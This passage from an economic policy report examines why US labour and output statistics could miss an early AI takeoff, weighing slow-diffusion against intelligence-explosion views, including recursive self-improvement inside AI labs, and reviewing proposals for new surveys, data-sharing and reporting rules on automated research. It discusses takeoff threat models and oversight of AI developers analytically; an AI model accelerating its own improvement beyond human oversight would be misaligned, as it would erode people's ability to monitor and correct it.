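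Simply adding a question about the amount of AI used would not solve this. Suppose 300 of about 6 million US employers accounted for the surge. If the Bureau drew firms at random, a round with 19,500 replies would include about one of the 300. That reply would represent all 300, so the national total would jump when it arrived and collapse in the next round if no such firm answered. Statisticians usually deal with such swings by surveying the largest firms every time, but a firm's number of employees is a poor guide to how much AI it uses, since a company with 40 staff could run more agents than one with 4,000.

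To protect confidentiality, statistical agencies also withhold figures that could reveal an individual company's data. If a category contained only two companies, each could subtract its own sales from the total to find the other's. Agencies would therefore have difficulty publishing a category narrow enough to isolate the leading AI developers, and a broader one would mix them with ordinary software companies.

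Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing in 2025. In the same analysis, it reports that OpenAI tripled its data-centre power capacity in both 2024 and 2025. An early takeoff would most likely happen at these companies, but an economic survey that counts each firm equally gives them no more weight than any other three firms.

The Census results on jobs show a faint sign of concentration. Tabarrok notes that at least 92 percent of firms reported that AI had not changed their employment in every sector except information, which includes software companies. These figures don't show how large the changes were.

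### Hiring that never happens

Statistics on layoffs and employment don't count jobs that were never created. If AI lets a new company employ 5 people where it would once have needed 50, the payroll survey records 5 new jobs. Researchers can estimate the missing 45 only by comparing the company with similar ones that don't use AI, and few of those may be left once AI is widespread.

In a small example from OpenAI's September report, several teams had held regular sessions to help researchers fix problems with their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as coding agents took over this work, and one team stopped holding the sessions and turned to other work. AI had replaced work that people used to do, but the report mentions no layoffs. In the November survey of 101 OpenAI staff, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40 percent of their team's headcount in exchange for three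 months of access to the best agents. A company that acted on this preference when planning its hiring could hire far fewer people without dismissing anyone.

New firms could also make the payroll figures too high, because BLS estimates the jobs they add from past patterns. In a simplified example, 10,000 firms open in a month, and similar firms have usually started with five workers each, so BLS estimates 50,000 jobs. If the founders use agents and hire only two people each, the true number is 20,000. The published total would be 30,000 too high until the next benchmark revision.

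Some founders might hire nobody, which would put their businesses outside both the payroll survey and the Census AI survey. The household survey would count these founders, but it would classify a designer as self-employed whether she served two clients on her own or ten with the help of AI agents. The Census Bureau's Nonemployer Statistics would show her higher receipts, but not why they rose. They are also published very late, with the 2024 edition scheduled for September 2026, according to a Bureau notice on Newsroom America.

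AI use among very small employers gives some reason to think that people working alone use it heavily. In Willison's analysis of the Census data, 23.3 percent of firms with one to four employees used AI in the autumn of 2026, compared with 21.1 percent of those with five to nine and 22.1 percent of those with 10 to 19. The differences are small, but they run against the usual pattern of larger firms using AI more.

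US job counts also leave out work done abroad. Suppose an American retailer pays a call centre in Manila $1 million a year and replaces it with an American AI service that costs $200,000. The lost jobs are in the Philippines, so US employment does not fall. If the retailer's sales stay the same, US GDP rises by $1 million because imports fall by $1 million. The accounts would show a better trade balance and higher productivity at the retailer, without linking either to AI. American figures would also show little of a takeoff inside a foreign AI company until its products or competitors reached the United States.

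### More code without as much more software

Even direct records of AI's work can mislead, because activity can grow much faster than useful output. In research that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads did not rise to match.

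A simple bottleneck could explain the difference. Suppose coding takes 36 percent of the work on a release, and the rest is deciding what to build, testing and review. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast and changes nothing else, the number of releases rises by 30 percent:

1/(0.64 + 0.36/2.8) ≈ 1.30

If AI later made the other work 2.8 times as fast too, releases would rise to 2.8 times their original level even though coding had not sped up any further. Someone tracking only code would date the surge in releases too early.

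GDP might show neither change. BEA values the software that firms write for their own use at cost, so recorded investment would stay the same if programmers' pay and headcount didn't change. Software sold to customers would count at its sale price, but 30 percent more releases would add little if people did not buy more software.

The same uncertainty applies inside AI companies. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, concludes from standard economic models that if each line was as useful and concise as before, coding agents alone had at least doubled researchers' output. That assumption is doubtful, since agents may write longer code than people would, and some OpenAI researchers complained of "AI slop". Others at METR disagree with Kwa.

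OpenAI warns that the tasks hardest to automate will become bottlenecks, and that research also depends on the supply of computing power. So rapid growth in code, tokens or agents' running time is a reason to look for a takeoff, but isn't enough to show that one has begun.

### Whether the economy or the laboratory moves first

How much these gaps matter depends on where the large changes start. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, because firms have to find reliable uses for a new technology, reorganise work around it and satisfy regulators and customers. Factories, for example, gained relatively little from electricity until their owners redesigned them around electric motors. If they are right, AI cannot transform the economy until many firms have changed how they work, and figures on adoption, hiring and output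 should give years of warning.

Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought think AI could automate AI research before it transforms most other work. An AI company can use a new model in its own research on the day training finishes, without persuading a customer or waiting for a regulator. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves its own software, designs better chips, or helps build more chip factories. Factories need land, machinery and electricity, so the factory loop would appear in investment and trade figures. The software loop could run on computers that companies already have, so very little of it would appear in those figures.

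Whether the software loop would keep accelerating depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. If AI does all the research, doubling that total again takes twice as much work, but the AI researchers are now 2^r times as productive. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before, so progress speeds up only if r is above 1. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next takes about 8.5 months when r is 1.5 and about 17 months when r is 0.5.

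This calculation assumes that AI researchers need only better software. If they also need large experiments, a shortage of computers could slow them down even when r is above 1. People may also remain a bottleneck. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

The calm economic data of 2026 can't settle the disagreement, because they are consistent with both views. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect most firms to see little effect this early. Davidson and colleagues would expect the same if the acceleration were still confined to AI companies.

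METR's findings fit the second view better. Research at Anthropic appears to have sped up while nearly all firms still reported that AI had not changed their employment. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from increasing over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself, less than a year away.

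That extrapolation relies heavily on an uncertain number. Lorica reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. The benchmarks also mostly have clear answers, while much of research is deciding which questions to ask. In July, METR (2026) had warned that benchmarks of AI research often lack a human comparison and may not resemble work on the most advanced models. A one-off doubling of the pace is also compatible with slow diffusion, whereas Davidson and colleagues' argument needs the pace to keep rising.

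Davidson and colleagues' view would gain support if AI companies got faster and faster improvements from the same amount of computing, with less human help, while adoption and employment elsewhere stayed on trend. A widening gap between the models these companies use internally and those they sell would also support it. Narayanan and Kapoor's view would gain support if AI research sped up for a while and then levelled off because experiments or human judgement had become the constraint. It would gain more support if employment and output changed gradually, starting in the firms that had reorganised their work most around AI.

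Outsiders can check very little of this. Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that information about the technology and its risks comes mainly from the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have recently published the trend in their models' pretraining loss, which measures how well a model can predict text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026) says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that companies rarely share such data. But pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so AI could become much better at research without any change in the published trend.

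## Proposals for closing the gaps

Most proposals for better AI statistics would extend surveys and records that governments already have. Goldschlag makes eleven recommendations of this kind. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026) includes questions that agencies could add to their surveys, drafted by Sam Manning of the research organisation GovAI. Neither Goldschlag nor Manning estimates what the proposals would cost, though Goldschlag says some would need extra money. For comparison, the plan to move the household survey partly online would cost about $60 million a year.

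### Occupations in employers' records

Employers' unemployment-insurance filings cover nearly all employees, but most states do not ask for workers' occupations. If they did, researchers could follow small groups that the household survey can't measure. For example, in an occupation with 350,000 workers aged 22 to 25, even a 1 percent fall in their number would be visible.

Washington State already requires employers to report occupation codes. Amazon and Microsoft are based there, so its records could help track software jobs before other states follow. The federal government has little direct power over what states collect, but the Foundation for American Innovation suggests that Congress could require occupation codes, pay states to modernise their systems, or offer model laws and technical standards. A House committee's draft budget for 2027 recommends that the Labor Department develop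 common standards, which would at least make the states' data comparable.

Goldschlag also suggests using income-tax returns, on which people write their occupation. The Census Bureau could match these descriptions to the worker records behind the Quarterly Workforce Indicators (QWI) without creating work for employers. But people describe their jobs in their own words, and because they file once a year, a change of occupation could take a year to appear.

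With either method, the QWI would still come out about nine months late. To speed them up, Goldschlag would add data from the federal National Directory of New Hires. Employers must report each new hire within 20 days, and states pass the reports on at least twice a month. If these reports included occupations, a sudden drop in the hiring of junior programmers could show up within weeks. This is one of the few proposals that would produce data quickly enough to help in a takeoff that lasts months.

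Even complete occupation records would leave out the self-employed and changes within a job. A programmer who stops writing software and starts supervising AI agents would probably keep the same occupation code. Employers would also have to match their job titles to the official list of occupations. The Foundation for American Innovation accepts that this would be a burden but thinks language models could do some of the work.

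### New questions for workers and employers

In March 2026, nine U.S. senators from both parties urged the Labor Department, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) and the Census Bureau to collect more data on AI and jobs (U.S. Senate, 2026). They suggested changes to three surveys and cited a statement attached to the 2026 budget in which Congress encouraged BLS to study AI's effects.

One proposal is to add questions about AI use to the Current Population Survey (CPS), a monthly household survey. Manning's draft has three monthly questions, on whether people used generative AI for work in the past month, how often, and whether their employer provided it. The CPS would cover about 47,000 workers, compared with 3,500 in the quarterly Real-Time Population Survey, so the margin of error would be less than a third as large. Researchers could also see whether the people who use AI keep their jobs,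 without relying on exposure scores. However, one person often answers the CPS for the whole household and may not know whether a spouse uses a chatbot at work.

Manning also proposes a longer yearly supplement, which would include a question on whether people use AI agents. The supplement would be less useful for measuring heavy use, because the highest answer on time saved is "4 or more hours" a week, about the same ceiling as in the Real-Time Population Survey. Respondents could be allowed to enter a number instead. The supplement also includes a question on whether AI has changed the size of the respondent's team, though Goldschlag considers worker surveys poorly suited to finding out why firms hire or dismiss people.

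The senators also want AI questions in the National Longitudinal Survey, which follows the same people for decades. BLS plans to start surveying a new group of young people in 2027 and was already testing the questionnaire in 2026. The AI questions could show how early use of AI affects careers, but most of the results would arrive far too late to warn of a fast takeoff.

#### The disagreement over JOLTS

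The proposals conflict most over the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS), the monthly survey of hires and departures. The senators want employers to report the occupations and pay of everyone they hire or lose, and how many hires, vacancies and layoffs are directly related to AI. Goldschlag supports the AI questions but would collect occupations from the insurance filings. The Foundation for American Innovation opposes adding detailed questions on occupations and pay because they would take employers much longer to answer and could reduce the response rate. Only about 7,000 to 8,000 businesses complete the survey each month.

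The small sample also makes it hard to count layoffs due to AI. In the Census Bureau's latest supplement, 2.0 percent of firms that used AI said it had reduced their employment over six months. If a quarter of 7,500 JOLTS respondents used AI and 2 percent of those had cut jobs because of it, the estimate would depend on about 38 employers over half a year, or about six a month. The number would be somewhat higher if the sample contained many large firms, but a monthly count would still be very erratic.

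A simple question on whether the employer uses AI would work better. On the same assumptions, BLS could compare hiring and departures at about 1,900 employers that use AI with those at 5,600 that don't. BLS could publish the results with the rest of JOLTS, about five weeks after each month ends.

#### More frequent detail from businesses

Goldschlag also proposes running the detailed AI supplement to the Census Bureau's fortnightly business survey every year and including AI questions in every edition of the mandatory Annual Business Survey. The annual survey collects more information about each firm, but its AI results are about two years old when published.

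*The Artificial Intelligence Data Authorization and Transparency (AI DATA) Act of 2026* (Kelly, 2026), a Senate bill, would go further by adding questions on AI adoption and its effects on workers to the fortnightly survey every quarter for ten years. In the last supplement, roughly 150 of the 117,000 employers that replied, or about one in 800, had used AI to replace a large number of tasks. Chance would typically move that number by about 12, and somewhat more once the Bureau weighted the replies, so a doubling within a quarter would be unmistakable.

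A longer questionnaire might discourage some businesses from replying. The Bureau could limit the burden by asking only two or three of the supplement's questions each quarter and the rest once a year.

### Linking firms' answers to their workers

The Census Bureau already knows which firms say they use AI, and it holds records of nearly all firms' workers. Goldschlag recommends linking the two so that the Bureau could compare hiring, departures and pay at firms that adopted AI in 2026 with those at similar firms that did not. This would replace guesses based on exposure scores with employers' own reports of their AI use, without giving anyone another form to fill in. Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a think tank, made the same proposal at a Senate hearing in July, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026).

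Linking is probably the best value among the proposals for jobs, since its main cost is staff time. But the fortnightly survey covers only the firms that reply, about a tenth of those the Bureau contacts, and its regular question does not distinguish light from heavy use. Firms often adopt AI while they are expanding or reorganising, so a difference in hiring would not prove that AI caused it. Following firms from before they adopted AI would help, though hiring at some of them would have differed from hiring at other firms even without AI.

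Goldschlag proposed expanding an experimental method that uses applications for employer tax numbers to identify new businesses that plan to develop or use AI. The method could provide early counts of AI start-ups and predict how many will hire staff within two years. It would miss a founder who describes her business as graphic design but uses AI agents for most of the work. Palagashvili asked for a faster measure of new one-person businesses, which would count that founder whether or not she mentioned AI.

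### Compulsory reports of AI-related job losses

Congress has been considering at least four bills on AI and employment data. *The Department of Labor and AI Data Sharing*, a briefing from the Conference Board, a business research group, describes the last two bills in the table.

| Bill | What it would add | What employers would have to report |
|---|---|---|
| AI DATA Act | Quarterly AI questions in the Census business survey and a yearly report on AI and the workforce | Nothing |
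| AI Workforce PREPARE Act | AI questions in federal surveys, measures of which tasks AI may automate, and a research hub | Whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Quarterly reports from the Labor Department | Layoffs, hiring, unfilled jobs and retraining substantially due to AI |
| Workforce Transparency Act | Published data on AI use at work | Nothing |

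Any of these bills that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

The two compulsory rules could produce very different numbers because of their wording. If a company closed a call centre with 400 staff after AI took over a quarter of the calls, it would report under the PREPARE Act that AI was a factor in the layoff. Under the Job Impacts Clarity Act, it might report 400 losses, 100 or none, depending on how its lawyers interpreted the word "substantially" in the Act.

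Asking companies to explain job losses has worked badly before, and a legal duty to answer would not give employers better information. The Conference Board points out that AI may be the main cause of a layoff, one of several causes, or part of a wider reorganisation. Goldschlag replies that employers can judge AI's effects more easily in the first years, before other changes build on it. That is a reasonable case for collecting the answers now, but not for treating the total as the number of jobs lost to AI. The reports would be more useful as a list of cases for researchers to examine.

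The Job Impacts Clarity Act also covers jobs that employers decide not to fill because of AI, which no official series records. This may be its most valuable part, but it covers only jobs that once existed, so it would miss the customer-service jobs that a start-up never created because of AI.

### Spending and output

The first official figures on how much American firms spend on AI should come from the 2025 Annual Integrated Economic Survey, which Goldschlag reports was due to include a question on AI expenses across many sectors. But the Census Bureau took almost 23 months to publish the 2024 results, and at that pace the 2025 figures would come out in late 2027. If spending doubled every year, it would be nearly four times its end-of-2025 level by then.

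The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) has promised experimental statistics on AI production by the end of 2026, which could lead to a separate AI account. Such an account could bring together data centres, chips, software and research that GDP now spreads across many categories. BEA could publish the account and revise its methods without changing the main GDP series. The account would still leave out the gains of firms that use AI.

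Christos Makridis and Erik Brynjolfsson's blueprint, published by the Brookings Institution in 2026, would add data on AI investment and use to the national statistics. Goldschlag notes their concern that the accounts miss AI's benefits to households, and suggests that CPS questions about AI use at home would help. The answers could show how many people use AI for tax returns or lessons. To estimate the benefits in dollars, BEA would also need to know how much time people saved and what that time was worth, and there is no market price for either.

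### Agreements with AI developers

AI developers have much better data on how intensively customers use AI than any survey could collect. Goldschlag suggests that developers share records of their business customers with statistical agencies, which would match them to their own files under strict confidentiality rules. The Census Bureau already does something similar with firms that hold patents.

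AI developers' records would include nearly all very large users, while a random sample of employers would miss most of them. Agencies could use the records to see whether firms that use the most AI hire fewer people. The records would miss firms that run free models on their own computers, and might miss those that buy AI through another company's cloud service.

Agencies and developers would also need common definitions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft classify conversations differently, so Goldschlag recommends a standard method for matching usage to tasks. He also describes a proposal to report usage by industry. This is difficult because official statistics classify each workplace separately, while a developer may know only which company pays the bill. For example, a supermarket chain's head office, warehouses and shops could share one account.

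#### The Labor Department's memorandums

The Labor Department has begun seeking data from companies, but on looser terms. Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* reported in August 2026 that the department had signed memorandums of understanding with technology companies. Keith Sonderling, the acting labor secretary, named OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon among the companies sharing data on how businesses use AI and where they expect adoption to go. He said the findings would be public, but Axios reported no terms or release dates. No data from the agreements appear to have come out by early December.

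The data are meant to support the department's AI Workforce Hub, which the administration announced in its July 2025 AI Action Plan. The plan also involves BLS, the Census Bureau and BEA in the work. The Department of Labor's *The Trump Administration's AI Action Plan is bringing agility to America's workforce* gave January as the launch date. In April, an official said the hub would launch in "the coming months", according to FedScoop's *Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub* (2026). By July, the Department of Labor's *AI Workforce Hub* page listed 41 founding partners that had committed to share data and insights.

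The Hub's partners include Microsoft, Ramp, Lightcast and LinkedIn as well as the four companies Sonderling named. Anthropic, xAI and ADP were not among them in July. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts*, Manning had proposed agreements with both Anthropic and xAI. Coding makes up a much larger share of Claude use than of ChatGPT use, so without Anthropic, figures built from the partners' data could understate how much AI is used for programming.

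The Conference Board warns that companies with sensitive results may decline to share data, and that participants will have to protect trade secrets and staff records. Developers could avoid much of the confidentiality problem by supplying totals instead of conversations. Refusals are harder to prevent while participation is voluntary, because a company can stop sharing just when its data become most interesting. A law could require the few largest developers to report without adding any work for ordinary employers.

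### Reports on research inside AI companies

None of these proposals would show how much of an AI company's own research its models do. OpenAI's figures on how often agents finish research tasks can't be compared with Anthropic's figures on the share of research that Claude leads, and either company could stop publishing its figures.

A reporting rule could require a few common measures, such as the share of computing used for research, the success rate of agents on tasks of a given length, and how far a company's best internal model leads the best one it sells. Only a handful of companies would have to report, and could do so monthly, because OpenAI and Anthropic already collect some of this information. But success rates depend on which tasks researchers choose to delegate, so an outside evaluator would need to check them.

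Neither California nor the European Union currently requires AI developers to report regularly how much of their research is done by AI. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and document how they trained the models. Developers might discuss research automation in the documents they produce under these laws.

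Companies would object that these measures reveal their research strategy, and Anthropic has already redacted much of the most informative evidence in METR's assessment. Developers could instead report confidentially to a government body, which would publish ranges or an industry total. With so few companies, though, even a total could let one of them infer a lot about its rivals. Governments may have to accept that officials will see much more than the public does.

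### Privacy and the ban on statistical noise

More detailed statistics are also more likely to reveal facts about individual people or firms. Suppose three companies in a county employ 40, 6 and 4 data scientists. If the Census Bureau published the exact total of 50, the largest company could work out that the other two employ 10 between them. Agencies can prevent this by adding a small random error, known as noise, and publishing 53, for example.

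On 4 June 2026, the Commerce Department banned the Census Bureau and BEA from adding noise to their statistics. Jarosz, Lee and Dick (2026) report in *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data* that the agencies must now rely mainly on withholding figures or making them less detailed, for example by rounding or combining groups. Census officials said that noise was hard to explain to the public and that accuracy was now the priority. Critics at a conference in August replied that the agencies' experts should choose the method, and that the order had bypassed the usual outside review.

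The order affects the plan to add occupations to the QWI. Splitting each county and industry into hundreds of occupations would create many tiny groups, and the Census Bureau would have to withhold or combine a lot of them. Withholding already removes about 28 percent of the state-level results from the Bureau's business survey. The Bureau's agreements with 12 states for the records behind the QWI also require it to add noise. The agreements remain in force for now, but the Bureau may have to renegotiate them.

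National figures would be affected much less because they cover larger groups. Jarosz and colleagues expect little disruption to the main economic indicators. The order also exempts working papers, so researchers could still link firms' answers about AI to worker records and publish what they find. But in August the Bureau announced that it would indefinitely delay the 2025 results of the American Community Survey. Researchers had used earlier editions to check whether the decline among young workers in ADP's records held nationally.

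### The Federal Reserve and political pressure

The Federal Reserve wants faster data for its own decisions. In July 2026, it announced the leaders of several task forces, including one on data sources (Federal Reserve, 2026). The economists Raj Chetty and Kevin Murphy and the former Walmart chief executive Doug McMillon lead the data task force, according to the Federal Reserve's *Data Sources* (2026) page. They are to look for new sources and better ways to collect data. Their recommendations are due by the end of the year, according to Axios' *Fed task forces are led by outsiders with chops* (2026).

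The Fed can't add questions to BLS surveys, but it can buy private data without waiting for Congress to approve the money. ADP's decision in 2025 to stop supplying the Fed with payroll records shows why it would need contracts that a supplier can't easily end.

A separate Fed task force covers AI's effects on productivity and jobs. CP24's *Andreessen, Chetty among leaders of US Fed's new task forces evaluating operations* (2026) names its leaders as the technology investor Marc Andreessen, the Microsoft executive Asha Sharma and Charles Jones, a Stanford economist on leave with Anthropic. All three know the industry well but have ties to companies that gain or lose from what people believe about AI and jobs.

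The Labor Department's Hub has a similar problem. Sonderling has said he expects AI to change and create jobs more than it causes widespread losses, and his department will present the companies' data. If BLS published the results on a fixed calendar, as it does with the monthly jobs report, officials would find it harder to delay bad news. The AI DATA Act would also write JOLTS and the longitudinal surveys into law, making them harder for an administration to end. But legal protection would not pay for interviewers, so the surveys could continue with shrinking samples.
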